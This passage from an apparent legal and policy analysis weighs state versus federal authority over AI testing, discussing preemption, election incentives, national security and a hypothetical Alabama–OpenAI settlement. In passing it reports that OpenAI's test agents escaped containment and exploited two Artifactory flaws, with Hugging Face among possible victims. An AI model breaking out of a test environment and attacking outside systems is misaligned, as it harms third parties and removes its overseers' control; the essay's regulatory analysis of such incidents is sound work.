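The White House raised a similar concern in its non-binding recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) summarises the recommendations' warnings against vague standards and open-ended liability. The concern applies well to a word like "unconscionable". It is less convincing as a reason to exempt AI companies, because other national businesses already face fifty sets of consumer and negligence laws and usually adopt one policy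 strict enough to satisfy them all.

Voters and legislators have shown limited support for such an exemption. Moriarty recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a bill's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation.

#### Consumer lawyers and technical safety

Lawyers who usually deal with misleading advertisements may judge an AI test badly. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen similarly argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems. ZwillGen was not writing about Alabama, but parts of Alabama's subpoena, such as the wording that seems to cover a dangerous model's weights, raise the same worry.

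Lack of expertise is a better reason to hire experts than to drop the case. Judges regularly decide disputes over medicines and aircraft with help from specialists on both sides. A lawyer needs little technical knowledge to ask why staff let a test continue after an alert, but would need a great deal to decide which network design OpenAI should use instead.

#### Election-year incentives

Most states elect their attorneys general, and suing an unpopular technology company can bring a candidate publicity. Robertson was running for the office while she led Alabama's investigation and discussed it on national television. Eight other states sued OpenAI over its products on 14 October, less than three weeks before the election (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, in *A view from DC*).

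No prominent critic seems to have accused Marshall or Robertson of acting for electoral reasons, and the timing alone is weak evidence that they did. The breach happened in July, so any prompt response would have fallen during the campaign. California sued after the election. The headline of Alabama's news release, which was more dramatic than the subpoena, is a clearer sign of political incentives. Elections also give attorneys general a reason to pursue companies that federal officials might prefer to leave alone.

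#### National security

Trump describes AI development as a race with "adversaries", and Cruz has said the Senate talks concern biological and nuclear threats. Federal agencies have classified information about such dangers and secure places to study dangerous models, while a state consumer-protection office generally has neither. This difference is the best argument for federal control over how companies test their models' hacking ability, particularly when the evidence includes working attacks on real software.

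But no federal agency has publicly taken action against OpenAI over the breach. Shortly before the June draft, Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, though Roll Call describes the reviews as voluntary. If Alabama deferred to the federal government now, it would be relying on powers that Congress has not yet granted or on an investigation that may not exist.

### OpenAI's position on regulation

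OpenAI has generally wanted the federal government to set safety rules for the most advanced models. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that AI should be regulated federally because of its importance to national security and competitiveness. In March 2025 the company proposed that developers get protection from state rules on frontier-model security in return for partnering voluntarily with the federal government.

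In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a compromise in which California would treat developers as complying with its rules if they had joined a similar European code or agreed to safety testing with a federal agency. OpenAI took all these positions before the breach. They mainly concern state rules written for advanced AI, so they do not amount to a claim that the company should be exempt from ordinary consumer law.

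Robertson told CBS that technology companies asking for regulation probably want a competitive advantage or, worse, have "lost control of their own AI devices". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has questioned their sincerity because they are also seeking exemptions from competition law so that they can agree to limits on AI development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

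Her first explanation is plausible. A large company can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival, and a single federal rule would be cheaper for OpenAI than many state ones. Her second describes roughly what happened in July. But a company that has lost control of its agents has a good reason to want rules, especially if it fears that competitors will save money by being less careful. Companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together might also need the exemption that makes Ferguson suspicious. The companies' motives are a reason to read their proposals closely, but not evidence of whether a particular rule would work.

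### If a settlement set the rules for OpenAI's tests

Suppose Alabama and OpenAI settled, and the company agreed to containment rules for every test it runs. The rules might bar test machines from using any internet-connected service and require staff to stop a run when an agent escapes.

Lawyers for the two sides would write the rules. OpenAI's engineers would know far more about the systems than state officials, so OpenAI could steer the state toward rules the company already followed. Hugging Face and other possible victims would have no right to take part. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments.

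Alabama would also need someone to check that OpenAI complied. It could require an independent assessor, as the FTC did when it settled with Zoom. The assessor would need access to OpenAI's logs and research models, and should report to the state even if OpenAI paid for the work.

Updating the rules would be harder. The agents exploited two flaws in Artifactory within two weeks, so a settlement that required OpenAI to fix only the first would soon have been out of date. A ban on all outside connections would have stayed relevant longer but might have blocked harmless tests that needed to download software. If a judge made the settlement a court order, changing it could require another hearing. The parties could reduce the delay by agreeing on a yearly review and letting the assessor approve urgent changes.

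The settlement would not bind other states. California could continue its lawsuit and demand stricter rules, and OpenAI would probably follow the strictest rules everywhere, since running separate tests for each state would be impractical. Alabama's rules could then protect people across the country who had no say in them. Several states could also negotiate together, as 46 did in the 1998 tobacco settlement, but a joint settlement would still leave Anthropic, Google and Meta free to test their models differently unless they signed it too.

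A later federal law might also displace the rules, even though Alabama had obtained them under a general statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked ordinary negligence claims. Mandatory outside audits of OpenAI's tests could look like a developer duty the FRONTIER Act would reserve for federal law. Alabama could answer that OpenAI had accepted the audits voluntarily. The Court accepted a similar argument in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), when it let passengers enforce an airline's own promises despite federal limits on state regulation. To avoid the dispute, Alabama and OpenAI could agree that their rules would end once an equally strict federal standard took effect.
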